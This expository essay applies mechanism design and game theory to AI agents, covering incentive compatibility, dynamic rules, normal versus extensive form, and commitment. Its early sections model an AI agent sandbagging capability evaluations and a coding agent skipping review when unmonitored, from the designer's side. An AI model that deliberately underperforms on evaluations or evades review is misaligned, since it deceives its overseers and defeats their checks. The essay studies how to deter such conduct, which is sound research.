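The designer fixes the rules and cannot change them later. The agent reports a type and receives a recommended action for each private signal it might see. It then sees its signal and acts. Its payoff is its own utility plus a reward that can depend on the report, the action and the state. A reward of minus infinity represents a ban. The report may be an evaluation score, an interview or a record from a trial deployment, so sandbagging (failing an evaluation on purpose) counts as a false report.

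The rules are incentive compatible if honest reporting followed by obedience is worth at least as much to the agent as any other combination of a report and a way of acting. Checking lies and disobedience separately isn't enough. Suppose a skilled coding agent could merge its code without review, which a basic one could not. The designer monitors agents that score as skilled and doesn't bother with those that score as basic. The skilled agent's payoffs are:

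| | Does the assigned work | Skips review |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as skilled | 5 | 2 |
| Scores as basic | 3 | 8 |

Lying alone lowers the agent's payoff from 5 to 3, and disobeying alone lowers it to 2. Doing both, which Bergemann and colleagues call a double deviation, raises it to 8.

An ex ante test catches the plan "score as basic, then skip review" because a complete policy includes both the score and what the agent does afterwards, so this plan is one row of the agent's table. The splitting formula implies that the test also covers obedience after each private signal that the agent thinks possible.

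The revelation principle is one of two theorems that make the framework usable. Under this principle, if the designer can get an outcome in equilibrium through one round of messages, however elaborate, it can also get that outcome by asking for the agent's type under rules that make honesty and obedience optimal. The designer then works out what message the reported type would have sent under the original rules. This gives the agent no new way to cheat, because an agent that can pass for another type could already send any message that type could.

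The other theorem characterizes the behavior that rewards can support. Suppose an agent finds a bug that is either serious or minor, and only the agent knows which. The designer wants it to report serious bugs and quietly patch minor ones. Without rewards, the agent gets 1 for reporting a serious bug and 0 for reporting a minor one, while it gets 3 for patching a serious bug and 4 for patching a minor one. A reward r for reporting works if 1 + r ≥ 3 and 4 ≥ 0 + r, so r can be anything from 2 to 4. If the agent instead got 4 for patching a serious bug, 2 for reporting a minor one and 3 for patching a minor one, with the payoff for reporting a serious bug still 1, no reward would work because r would have to be both at least 3 and at most 1.

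The general condition requires that cyclically swapping the assigned actions among any set of signals never raises the agent's total utility. Rewards that depend only on the action add the same amount to the totals before and after the swap, so they can't make a failing plan meet the condition. In the workable case, the assigned actions total 1 + 4 = 5 and the swapped ones 3 + 0 = 3, while in the other case the totals are 4 and 6. Bergemann and colleagues apply a similar condition to reports, but they value each false report by assuming the agent then takes its best available action. They prove that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient when there are finitely many types, the plan doesn't randomise, and rewards depend on the report and action but not on the state.

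Their treatment of sandbagging is much narrower. The designer wants the action to equal a state θ, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The agent wants θ + b, where b is its bias, and cannot take an action above its capability c. The designer can cap the action and, if it knew b and c, would set the cap at the smaller of c and 1 − b. Suppose a weaker model has c = 0.7 and b = 0.1, and a stronger one has c = 1 and b = 0.4. Their ideal caps are 0.7 and 0.6, so the stronger model would deliberately fail the capability evaluation to get the higher cap. If the biases are swapped, the ideal caps are 0.6 and 0.9. The stronger model then has no reason to hide its capability, and the weaker one can't fake the capability needed to get the 0.9 cap.

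Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of this for a continuous range of capabilities. An evaluation does as well as knowing the type if bias falls as capability rises, but no better than one common cap if bias rises with capability. The proof covers only this quadratic-loss example and only rules that cap the action from above, so it illustrates an incentive but doesn't predict how any particular evaluation will perform.

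### When today's report changes tomorrow's rules

Bergemann and colleagues call their framework "ultimately static", but it can represent an agent that takes a thousand steps by treating the whole trajectory as a single action. The ex ante inequality then compares complete trajectories and places no condition on what the agent would do after departing from the recommended one.

Suppose a skilled agent faces two evaluations, and its payoff depends on both scores.

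| First score | Second score | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 10 |
| Honest | Low | 6 |
| Low | Low | 8 |
| Low | Honest | 3 |

The last payoff is small because an honest second score exposes the first one, and the designer then restricts the agent's access. A complete policy specifies the first score, the second score after an honest first, and the second score after a low first. Each can be honest or low, so there are eight policies. Always scoring honestly, even after a low score, yields 10, and no other policy yields more, so the rules pass the ex ante test. But an agent that has already scored low once, perhaps because of a bug, gets 8 by scoring low again and only 3 by scoring honestly. Like the incumbent's plan to fight, the instruction to be honest after a low score is part of an optimal policy ex ante, but following it is no longer optimal once the situation arises.

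*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) builds a framework in which this failure matters. At each date the agent has a private type, which can change over time and depend on its earlier actions. It reports a type, receives permissions and a recommendation, sees a private signal, and acts. The designer may see only some public result of the action, which can affect the current reward and the next date's permissions. The model separates what the agent is able to do from what it is permitted to do, and the agent chooses among actions that meet both conditions.

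Dynamic incentive compatibility requires honesty and obedience from now on to be the agent's best course at every date and after every history that could arise, including histories that only an earlier deviation could produce. Tian gives an equivalent test that looks at one date at a time. Let τ be the agent's true type, z a summary of the public history, and V(τ, z) the value of being honest and obedient from here on. The value of reporting τ̂ today is

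W(τ, z; τ̂) = E[ the largest, over permitted actions a the agent can take, of E( u(a) + reward + δ × V(next type, next z) ) ]

where u(a) is the agent's own utility from the action and δ discounts the future. The outer average runs over the recommendation and the private signal, and the inner one over what the agent still doesn't know when it acts. There are three conditions:

- Recursive obedience: after an honest report, the recommended action attains the maximum, for every recommendation and every private signal.
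- Recursive honesty: W(τ, z; τ) is at least W(τ, z; τ̂) for every type τ̂ that the agent can pass for.
- Promise consistency: V(τ, z) equals W(τ, z; τ), so the future value that earlier choices counted on is the value the agent actually gets.

An agent that lies today can also disobey the recommendation meant for the type it is imitating. The formula covers these double deviations by using the agent's best action after the lie. The test treats the agent as honest and obedient again from the next date on.

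Checking such short deviations is enough to rule out profitable longer ones. At the last date on which the agent deviates, the three conditions make honesty and obedience at least as good, so removing that deviation doesn't lower the value. Repeating this step removes every deviation without lowering the value, so the original plan of deviations can't have been profitable. The argument needs the conditions to hold at states that earlier deviations lead to, so Tian cannot restrict the test to the honest path. Tian proves the equivalence for a finite horizon, and for an infinite one if payoffs far in the future become negligible.

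The two-evaluation rules fail recursive honesty after a low first score. The designer can fix this by raising the payoff for "low, then honest" from 3 to at least 8, but no higher than 10, so that honesty remains optimal at the start. Setting it at exactly 8 does not weaken the deterrent against sandbagging, because an agent considering a low first score would already have planned to score low again and get 8, so the penalty for switching to honesty did not affect its choice.

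Tian's revelation principle guarantees such a repair. The new rules treat an honest report after a lie as the old rules treated whatever the agent would have done at that point, and on-path behavior stays the same. Off-path honesty therefore matters for a single agent facing fixed rules mainly because runs go wrong. A designer who wants an agent to recover after a first violation has to check the incentive to recover directly, because the ex ante score contains no information about it.

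Tian's applications are, like the sandbagging example, deliberately stylized. In one, the designer gives the agent less autonomy than it would if it knew how much the agent privately values autonomy. This reduction shrinks over time as the agent's initial private information becomes less relevant. If 80% of the agent's value for autonomy carries over from each date to the next, the reduction at the fifth date is about 41% of the reduction at the first, ignoring a further reduction that applies when the designer can't offer strong enough rewards for obedience. But Tian assumes here that a report affects only the current date's autonomy and payments, not later rules. This removes the link between dates that the general framework introduces. The assumption also fits badly with the solution, in which autonomy at every later date depends on the agent's initial type, which the designer can learn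 only from the agent's first report.

Bergemann and colleagues also worry that the designer might revise the rules after seeing what the agent has done. Tian's designer fixes all the rules before the first date. These rules can depend on the agent's history in any way the designer likes, but the designer can't change them later.

### Obeying at every step

With several agents, whether they would obey off the path can affect what happens on it, as in the entry game. *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (Sun and Nayyar, 2026) studies two agents who jointly control a system over a fixed number of steps. Everyone sees the current state and the full history. At each step, the designer privately recommends an action to each agent, who is free to ignore it. The timing of such messages also matters. Sun and Nayyar require obedience to be optimal for each agent at every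 step and after every history, provided the other agent obeys.

Sun and Nayyar's recursive test resembles Tian's without the reports. When the recommendations depend only on the current state, the test computes each agent's value of future obedience by working back from the last step. Sun and Nayyar prove that obedience is then optimal everywhere if and only if each recommendation the designer might send maximises the expected sum of the agent's current reward and the value of the next state. The agent calculates this expectation using what its own recommendation reveals about the other agent's. They also show that, once the later values are fixed, these conditions are linear in the probabilities of the recommendations.

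One of their illustrations has two agents sharing a channel that can carry three packets per step. An agent earns 1 for each packet it gets through. If the two send more than three, nothing gets through and each loses 0.1. Suppose each has two packets waiting at the last step. The designer would like both to send one, which is fair, but an agent that expected the other to send one would send two. So the designer sometimes has to tell one agent to send two. Let p be the probability of recommending one each, and q the probability of each unequal pair. An agent told to send one gets 1 by obeying, and by sending two it gets 2 or -0.1, depending on what the designer told the other. Obedience requires

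p + q ≥ 2p − 0.1q

or p ≤ 1.1q. Since p + 2q = 1, the unequal pairs need a combined probability of at least 0.645. In Sun and Nayyar's ten-step computation, this probability rises from 0.02 at the first step to 0.64, presumably because a packet held back early can still go out later.

The same computation gives the designer a total of 43.33. A designer who could dictate every action, and only had to guarantee each agent the same total reward over the run, would get 43.55. Sun and Nayyar call the difference the cost of sequential rationality. The comparison is loose because guaranteeing an agent's total reward is a weaker constraint than even an ex ante incentive to obey. It also depends on 43.33 being the most an obedient scheme can achieve, and their argument for that fails.

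They claim that an algorithm finds the designer's best scheme by working back from the last step and choosing, in each state, whichever recommendations are best for the designer from there on, among those the agents will obey. A two-step example contradicts this. At the first step, agent 1 chooses C, which gives it 0 and the designer 100, or D, which gives it 2 and the designer 0. At the second step, both agents choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 10 and the designer gets 1. If both choose B, each gets 1 and the designer gets 0. If they differ, everyone gets 0.

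The algorithm starts at the second step and recommends A after either first move, because A gives the designer 1 and B gives 0. Agent 1 then expects 10 from the second step whatever it does first. It will therefore obey only a recommendation of D, which gives it 2 at the first step where C gives 0, and the designer's total is 1. The designer could instead recommend C, followed by A if agent 1 chooses C and B if it chooses D. Agent 1 would then get 0 + 10 from C and 2 + 1 from D, so it would obey. At the second step, neither agent gains by departing from a recommendation of A or B when the other obeys. This scheme passes Sun and Nayyar's own recursive test and gives the designer 101.

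The mistake is in the proof of optimality, which checks a rival scheme's first-step recommendations against the future values that the algorithm has computed. The rival scheme has different future values, and these make agent 1 obey. The example also undermines the paper's claim that the designer never needs to look beyond the current state. If the state doesn't record whether agent 1 chose C or D, only a scheme that uses the history can recommend B after D. The mistake doesn't affect the test for obedience, so the designer can reach a total of 43.33 in the channel example, but that may not be the highest.

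Tian's recursion for the designer avoids the error by requiring the state to include any promises about the future that current incentives depend on. In the two-step example, the promise is to recommend B after D. The agents would follow that recommendation, but by then the designer would rather recommend A, which is worth 1 to it, than B, which is worth 0. A designer that chose its recommendations afresh at the second step would end up with 1 instead of 101.

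## What do the normal form and the extensive form each record?

In the entry game, the table gives the payoffs for every pair of policies, but Selten's test for empty threats uses the tree. A tree records details that a table leaves out, such as who moves first, what a player knows when it moves, and whether it makes a decision in one step or two. Trees that differ in these details can have the same table, and game theorists disagree about whether the differences should matter to rational players who already have the table.

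### Four ways to redraw a tree

F. B. Thompson's 1952 RAND memorandum, *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, describes four small transformations of a game tree that do not change its reduced normal form. Thompson showed that these four are enough to turn any tree into any other with the same reduced normal form.

- Coalescing moves: if a player makes two choices in a row and learns nothing in between, one larger choice can replace them.
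- Interchanging moves: if one player moves right after another without seeing what the other did, they can swap places.
- Adding a superfluous move: a player gets a choice at a point where nothing depends on it, and cannot tell this point from others where its choice matters.
- Inflating or deflating an information set: if only a player's own earlier action separates two of its information sets, they can merge, and a merged set can split again in the same way.

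Two of these changes turn the entry game into a game with simultaneous moves. One adds a superfluous choice, so that the incumbent must choose between fighting and accommodating even when the entrant stays out, where the payoffs are (0, 2) either way. The incumbent chooses without learning whether the entrant came in, so the other change can swap the order of the two firms' moves. The table still has the same four cells, but the only subgame is now the whole game, so the threat to fight passes Selten's 1965 test.

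Inflating and deflating concern memory. Suppose the coding agent cannot remember whether it skipped the test or ran it and saw a pass, though it would remember a fail. "Untested" and "test passed" then form one information set. The agent now has three information sets and eight policies, which reduce to the same six as before once idle instructions are removed. An agent that knows its own policy can work out whether it ran the test, because the policy specifies whether to test, unless it might have departed from that policy.

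In *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, Elmes and Reny (1994) argue that this last change alters the strategic features of a game. They also show that the change is unnecessary, because coalescing, interchanging and a modified way of adding superfluous moves are enough to bring any finite tree with perfect recall to its reduced normal form.

### One choice or two

Coalescing looks like the most harmless of the four changes, because no player gains or loses any information about another. It can still change which equilibria are subgame perfect. Suppose player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 2, or enter and pick T or M. Player 2 sees whether player 1 has entered but not whether she picked T or M, and picks L or R. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

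| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Enter with T | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Enter with M | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In the two-step tree, player 1 first decides whether to enter and, if she does, picks T or M. Entering starts a subgame in which T gives her a higher payoff than M whatever player 2 does, so she picks T. Player 2 then does best with L, which yields 1 instead of 0. Entering therefore gives player 1 a payoff of 3, more than the 2 she gets by not entering. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 enters and plays T, and player 2 plays L.

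In the one-step tree, player 1 picks Out, T or M in a single move. Player 2's information set contains the points after T and after M, so the only subgame is the whole game. Out against R is now subgame perfect, because player 1 would drop from 2 to 1 or 0 by entering against R, and player 2 gets 2 whatever it planned when player 1 stays out. Sequential equilibrium, which also requires sensible beliefs, doesn't rule this outcome out either. R is a best response for player 2 if it believes M is at least as likely as T, and the one-step tree allows that belief because player 1 could enter with M by mistake as easily as with T.

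The full table for the two-step tree has four rows, because a strategy that plays "Out" still includes a choice between T and M, which is never used. Merging the two "Out" rows gives the three-row table of the one-step tree. The two trees therefore have the same reduced normal form, even though Out against R passes in one and fails in the other.

The three-way choice can also be split into a T-first tree, where player 1 decides whether to take T and, if she declines, chooses between Out and M. Out against R is again subgame perfect in this tree. Player 1's second choice does not start a subgame, because player 2's information set after M also contains the point after T. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) compares the T-first and two-step trees in almost the same game, with a payoff of 4 where this one has 3. It is hard to explain why the choice among the three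 trees should matter to rational players.

### Is the table enough?

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, hold that players shouldn't care about the difference between two game trees with the same reduced normal form. They give three conditions that an equilibrium seems to need to be self-enforcing: backward induction, iterated dominance (the solution should survive the removal of policies that are never better than some alternative), and invariance (trees with the same reduced normal form should have the same solution).

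On this view, subgame perfection is too weak a test in the one-step tree, and the table already contains the reason to reject Out against R. M gives player 1 at most 0, while Out always gives 2, so player 1 has no reason to choose M. With M eliminated, L is better than R for player 2 against T and equally good against Out, so R can be eliminated too. Player 1 then chooses T, which gives 3, over Out, which gives 2. Player 2 could reason the same way when its turn comes, since player 1 has given up a certain 2 and only T could have made that worthwhile.

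The result of this kind of deletion can depend on the order in which strategies are deleted. Hillas and Kohlberg give a game in which player 1 gets 2 from playing T against L, 1 from playing T against R, and 0 from playing M or B. Player 2 gets 0 against T whatever it does, but prefers L against M and R against B. If someone deletes B first, R is never better than L for player 2 and sometimes worse, so the prediction is L. If they delete M first, the prediction is R. Kohlberg and Mertens therefore make the solution a set of equilibria instead of a single one. *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Hillas, 1990) describes their stable set as a minimal closed set of equilibria such that every slightly perturbed version of the game has an equilibrium close to the set. Their definitions differ in what counts as a slight perturbation. Hillas found that none of them met every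 requirement Kohlberg and Mertens had argued for, and he proposed one that does.

The traditional defence of the table is that players may as well form complete plans simultaneously and independently at the start. *The normal form is not sufficient* (2001) argues against this defence and traces it through Roger Myerson to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Hillas and Kohlberg defend a more careful version. They accept that games have a structure in time and that arguments such as backward induction are valid, but argue that a player deciding in advance could consider everything that would influence her during play, and that it would affect her incentives in the same way.

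Selten and others reply that the reduction loses information. In the two-step tree, if player 1 enters by mistake, she still has to choose between T and M, and she will pick T. In the one-step tree, a mistake takes her straight to T or M, with no second choice. The table does not record whether she gets that second choice. Hillas and Kohlberg's argument is convincing about deliberate choices, but it does not settle what player 2 should believe after a mistake, which depends on how mistakes happen.

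The tree-based argument has its own weakness, because it assumes that players remain rational after a move that rational players would not make. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss several critics who object that such a move is evidence against that assumption. Hillas and Kohlberg answer that the assumption does no harm if the move was obviously foolish, because no rational player would make it anyway. But entering in the two-step tree is not obviously foolish, because judging whether it was a mistake requires working out what would happen next.

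Perea writes in *Transformations of Games* that invariance to a transformation is desirable if one believes that the transformation does not change the game's strategic features. So the dispute is partly about which transformations meet this condition. Elmes and Reny reject inflating and deflating, and someone who thinks players might make mistakes could also reject coalescing.

In the Centipede game, two players take turns, and on each turn a player can either take the pot and end the game or pass and let the pot grow. Battigalli (2024), in *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method*, reports that people in experiments who play move by move behave differently from people who choose a reduced strategy, which specifies in advance when, if ever, they would take the pot. This doesn't show that the difference is rational, but predictions of human play based on the reduced table will probably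 contain errors.

Battigalli explains a similar difference in one model of play by counting policies. Models of this kind typically start from a naive player who picks at random, and let more sophisticated players respond to less sophisticated ones. Suppose the naive player has up to three turns. Four of its eight complete policies take the pot at the first turn, but only one of its four reduced policies does. A uniform random choice therefore ends the game at once with probability 1/2 in the full table and 1/4 in the reduced one. Removing duplicate rows changes the naive player's behaviour, even though it is harmless for a player who maximises its payoff.

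### Finding the tree inside the table

Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) brings the two sides closer together by restricting mistakes. It starts from policies that give every row positive probability. If one row gives a player a lower payoff than another, given what the others do, the player must choose the worse row at most ε times as often as the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such policies as ε shrinks to zero.

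The equilibrium in which player 1 stays out and player 2 plays R fails this test. When player 2 almost always plays R, T gives player 1 about 1 and M gives her 0, so M is the worse mistake. If ε is 0.01 and player 1 enters with T by mistake once in 100 games, she may enter with M at most once in 10,000. When player 2 has to move, T is therefore at least a hundred times as likely as M, and L is better than R. The same argument rules out every equilibrium in which player 1 stays out and player 2 randomises, because T gives player 1 more than M whatever player 2 does. The only equilibrium left is the one in which player 1 enters with T and player 2 plays L.

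The two-step tree gives one possible reason why people would make worse mistakes less often, a restriction that can otherwise seem arbitrary. If player 1 intends to stay out, she needs only one slip to reach T, because after entering by mistake she picks T on purpose, but she needs two slips to reach M. The table does not show these steps, but M's lower payoff also makes it the less likely mistake under the restriction.

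Eric van Damme proved in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984) that a proper equilibrium of a table is quasi-perfect in every tree with that table. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player's policy is best at every information set, assuming that the other players might make small mistakes but the player itself will make no more. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium, and Kohlberg and Mertens proved a similar theorem for sequential equilibrium directly. An analyst who has only the table can therefore find an equilibrium that is sequentially rational in any tree that could have produced it.

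Hillas and Kohlberg report a partial converse. If the same sequence of mistakes justifies an equilibrium as quasi-perfect in every tree with a given table, that sequence also justifies it as proper. This can fail if each tree may have its own sequence of mistakes. *Perfect and Proper Equilibria* (1996) gives an equilibrium that is quasi-perfect in every such tree but not proper.

Asheim (1999) reaches a related conclusion without assuming that the players are in equilibrium. His test, proper rationalizability, uses only the normal-form table. In almost every game with perfect information, only policies that lead to the backward-induction outcome pass it.

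Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993) look for the tree's structure directly in the payoffs. They consider blocks of the table, each formed by some of a player's policies and some of the others' policies. A block is an information set for the player if, for any two of its policies r and s in the block, it also has a policy there with the payoffs of r when the others stay inside the block and the payoffs of s when they do not. This property, called strategic independence, means that the player can choose what to do when the others stay inside the block without changing the payoffs when they do not. A block that is an information set for every player is a normal-form subgame.

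In the example, the block of T, M, L and R qualifies. Player 2's choice between L and R affects the payoffs only if player 1 enters, so player 2 can treat that case separately. Player 1's condition holds trivially because the block contains all of player 2's policies. Requiring an equilibrium within the block gives T against L. This requirement therefore excludes Out against R, even in the one-step tree.

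The block of Out, M, L and R does not qualify because player 2 can't tell M from T, and so has no policy that acts like L against M and like R against T. This matches the T-first tree, where player 1's later choice between Out and M did not start a subgame. Mailath and colleagues prove that their structures correspond closely to the information sets and subgames of trees, and use these structures to build table-based counterparts of subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium.

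These results show that the table contains enough information for sequential reasoning, but they don't end the dispute. Someone who thinks player 1 really has only one move, and might slip to M as easily as to T, can still accept Out against R.

### When the table is too large to write

Even if the table leaves out nothing important, its size is a problem. With n yes-or-no signals and two acts, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ policies. Merging duplicates does not reduce this number, because every situation can occur whatever the agent does, so any two policies differ in a situation the agent could face.

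| Signals | Situations | Complete policies | Numbers in the sequence form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | a 309-digit number | 2,048 |

The last column describes the sequence form, which Bernhard von Stengel, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo developed in the 1990s. Farina also credits work by I. Romanovskii from 1962. As in the Kuhn poker count, each number is the product of the player's own probabilities for its actions up to and including a given one. This series of actions is called a sequence.

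The coding agent needs eight such numbers. Write x(test) for the probability that it tests, x(pass, ship) for the probability that it tests and would ship after a pass, and so on. Four equations make the numbers consistent:

x(skip) + x(test) = 1

x(skip, ship) + x(skip, hold) = x(skip)

x(pass, ship) + x(pass, hold) = x(test)

x(fail, ship) + x(fail, hold) = x(test)

The last two sums both equal x(test), because chance decides between a pass and a fail and the agent must be ready for either. The expected payoff multiplies each final number by the chance probabilities and payoffs of the endings it can lead to:

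U = 1 × x(skip, ship) + 0 × x(skip, hold) + 6.3 × x(pass, ship) − 0.7 × x(pass, hold) − 6.3 × x(fail, ship) − 0.3 × x(fail, hold)

For the policy of testing, shipping after a pass and holding after a fail, the formula gives 6.3 − 0.3 = 6, as in the table. For the random mixture from the discussion of Kuhn's theorem, x(skip, ship) is 0.3, x(pass, ship) is 0.7, x(fail, ship) is 0.2 and x(fail, hold) is 0.5. The formula gives 3.3, the same as before.

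The formula is linear, meaning that it adds up multiples of the unknowns without multiplying any two together. Using separate probabilities at each information set would introduce products, such as the probability of testing times the probability of shipping after a pass, which make optimisation harder. In a two-player game, the expected payoff is linear in each player's numbers while the other's stay fixed. If the game is also zero-sum, so that one player gains what the other loses, a linear program (which maximises a linear formula under linear constraints) can find an equilibrium. The size of this program is proportional to the size of the tree, not the table.

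The method needs perfect recall, because each information set must follow from a single sequence of the player's own actions. If the coding agent forgot whether it had tested, the equation for its next choice would have no single number to put on the right-hand side.

The sequence form omits some of the same information as the reduced normal form. When x(test) is 0, all four numbers after the test are also 0, so they do not show what the agent would do after a pass. According to Farina's notes, sequence-form strategies that do not randomise correspond one to one with reduced policies. But the equations keep the order of the player's moves, unlike a list of policies. An analyst can use this order to give each action a small probability and then see what the player would do at information sets it would otherwise never reach.

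Given van Damme's theorem, *Efficient evolutionary dynamics with extensive-form games* (Gatti, Panozzo and Restelli, 2018) goes too far in claiming that the sequence form can be used to find refinements such as sequential equilibrium while the normal form can't. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) compute a normal-form proper equilibrium for any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall. They do this by solving a series of linear programs, in time polynomial in the size of the tree. By the theorem, the result is also a sequential equilibrium. The solution is defined by the normal form, although the algorithm avoids writing the normal form out.

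Methods designed for tables do not always work unchanged on sequences. Gatti and colleagues study replicator dynamics, a learning rule that raises the probability of each plan in proportion to how well it does. Applied directly to sequences, the rule violates the equations, and even the root, which should always have probability 1, gets another value. Their corrected version evaluates a sequence by setting the probabilities of its actions to 1 and keeping the player's current probabilities everywhere else. They prove that this version produces the same behaviour over time as the original rule on the table. However, Farina notes that the multiplicative weights learning algorithm can run as if on the full table of reduced policies, with the computation in each round proportional only to the size of the tree.

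### One player for every information set

The agent form is another way to keep the representation small. It replaces each player with a group of agents, one for each of the player's information sets. All the agents in a group receive the original player's payoff, but each controls only the choice at its own information set. The coding agent becomes four agents with two actions each, so the analyst lists eight actions instead of sixteen policies.

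In the agent form, the player can no longer change several actions together. For example, no single change improves the policy worth 1 that skips the test and ships but would hold after either result. This policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium in the agent form, because the agent that could start the test and the agent that could ship after a pass each take the other's bad choice as given. Gatti and colleagues also point to a computational drawback. Finding a player's best reply in this form is a highly non-linear problem, because it involves products of probabilities that the sequence form avoids.

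Selten's trembling-hand perfection treats a player's slips at each information set as separate, which makes it perfection in the agent form. Under this concept, a player can distrust her own later choices. Hillas and Kohlberg describe an example from Jean-François Mertens in which two people want the same decision and vote on who should make it. If each votes for the other, the right decision follows automatically. If each votes for themselves, a coin toss picks one of them. A wrong decision hurts both people, but it hurts the person who made it slightly more.

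A voter who is sure of deciding correctly has no reason to hand the decision over. In the only equilibrium without dominated policies, both vote for themselves and then decide correctly. But in any trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, at least one of them votes for the other with certainty. One of the two must be at least as likely as the other to slip when deciding, and that person does better by letting the other decide. Quasi-perfection avoids this result because players ignore the chance that they will slip later.

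Blume and Meier (2019) point out in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that quasi-perfect equilibria can include dominated actions in the agent form, while trembling-hand perfect equilibria can include dominated policies in the normal form. Their refinement excludes both, and they know of no other that does.

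## When does fixing a policy in advance amount to a commitment?

The incumbent's threat to fight in the entry game is not credible because the incumbent is free to accommodate once the entrant has come in. If something forced the incumbent to fight, and the entrant knew it, the entrant would stay out. Whether fixing an agent's policy in advance puts it in that stronger position depends on whether "fixed" means that the agent has made a plan, that it cannot revise the plan, or that others know it cannot.

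A small game separates these meanings. A leader chooses Up or Down, and a follower chooses Left or Right. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower does best with Left against Up and Right against Down. If they choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, the follower expects this and plays Left, and the leader gets 2.

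### A plan that binds and a plan that doesn't

The leader would rather end up at Down and Right, which is worth 3 to it. Telling the follower that it plans to play Down achieves nothing, because the leader would still gain 1 by switching to Up. The follower knows this and plays Left. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) makes this point using the same game with 1 subtracted from each of the leader's payoffs.

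Suppose the leader sets a machine to play Down and cannot reset it. If the follower sees this, its best reply is Right, and the leader gets 3. If the follower doesn't see this, it still expects Up and plays Left, so the leader gets 1, the lowest payoff in the table.

| Leader's payoff after planning Down | Follower doesn't learn of the plan | Follower learns of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Leader can revise the plan | 2 | 2 |
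| Leader cannot revise the plan | 1 | 3 |

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) credits Thomas Schelling with stating in 1960 that a useful commitment has to be irreversible and that the rival has to learn of it reliably. A leader that commits in secret therefore does worse than one that doesn't commit.

All four cases have the same original payoff table and differ only in the tree. As Battigalli and colleagues argued about plans in general, binding oneself is a further move that belongs in a larger tree. In the case worth 3, the leader makes that move first and the follower sees it, so backward induction leads to Down and Right. Listing the leader's complete policies in a table doesn't give the leader that move.

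### Binding oneself to a mixture

The leader can do better than 3 by binding itself to a random choice. If it plays Down with probability p, the follower gets p from Right and 1 − p from Left, so it is willing to play Right when p is at least 1/2. The leader then gets

4 × (1 − p) + 3 × p = 4 − p

which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 3.5. At exactly 1/2 the follower is indifferent, so this result needs ties to go the leader's way. A leader that can't count on that can play Down 51% of the time and get 3.49.

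Conitzer points out that tossing a coin to decide which action to lock in is different from committing to the odds, because the follower then sees how the coin landed. It plays Left after Up and Right after Down, and the leader averages 2.5. To get 3.5, the leader needs the follower to know the odds but not the outcome. The leader also has to play whichever action the coin selects, although it would gain 1 by playing Up whenever the coin selects Down. One observed action can't show the follower that the leader does this, since a single Down is compatible with almost any odds. The follower needs to inspect the randomising device or watch a long run of choices. Security patrols come close to meeting these conditions, and Conitzer cites applications to Los Angeles airport and the US Coast Guard. An attacker who watches for weeks can learn how often guards visit a place, but not where they will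 be tomorrow.

A tree for this game has infinitely many first moves, one for each value of p. In a larger game with ten actions, rounding the probabilities to whole percentages still leaves about 4.3 trillion mixtures. Conitzer therefore works from the original table. For each of the follower's actions, a linear program finds the leader's best mixture among those that make that action a best reply, and the leader then chooses the best of these mixtures. In the example, the best mixture that leads the follower to play Left is playing Up every time, which is worth 2, and the best that leads to Right is the even mix, which is worth 3.5.

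A leader that commits to a single action can do worse than if it had not committed. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, a leader that commits to Rock loses to Paper. This no longer happens when the leader can commit to a mixture of actions. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) prove that such a leader gets at least its payoff from any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because it could always commit to its equilibrium policy, to which the follower's equilibrium policy is already a best reply. The result extends to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately advises each player and both want to obey. Conitzer explains this extension by noting that the mediator has to make obedience worthwhile for both players, while a committed leader only has to make it worthwhile for the follower.

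### How well the follower has to see

In most models of commitment, the leader moves first and the follower sees the move perfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) dropped the second assumption and found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage.

Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's action that is wrong 1% of the time, and is certain that the leader will play Down. If the report is Up, the follower attributes this to error and still plays Right. But then the leader can switch to Up and get 4, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to play Down. The only equilibrium without randomising is the old one, in which the leader plays Up, the follower ignores the report and plays Left, and the leader gets 2. The same argument works for an error rate of one in a million.

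van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's claim depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, give the formulas for this very game. With an error rate of 1%, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays Down 99% of the time. A report of Up is then equally likely to be true or false, since 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 × 0.01, so the follower is willing to randomise after it. It plays Right about 49% of the time after a report of Up and always after a report of Down. These odds make the leader indifferent between its two actions, and it gets about 2.99. As the noise shrinks, this payoff approaches 3. A third equilibrium gives the leader about 2.01.

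Van Damme and Hurkens also propose a theory of how rational players select among equilibria, and it selects the one worth 2.99. Oechssler and Schlag study populations of learning players and get less favourable results. Under most of the learning rules they study, play can settle at the outcome worth 2, and often only there. The only rule that always leads to the leader's preferred outcome is one in which players continuously adjust towards the best reply, and Oechssler and Schlag consider the information it requires players to have somewhat unrealistic.

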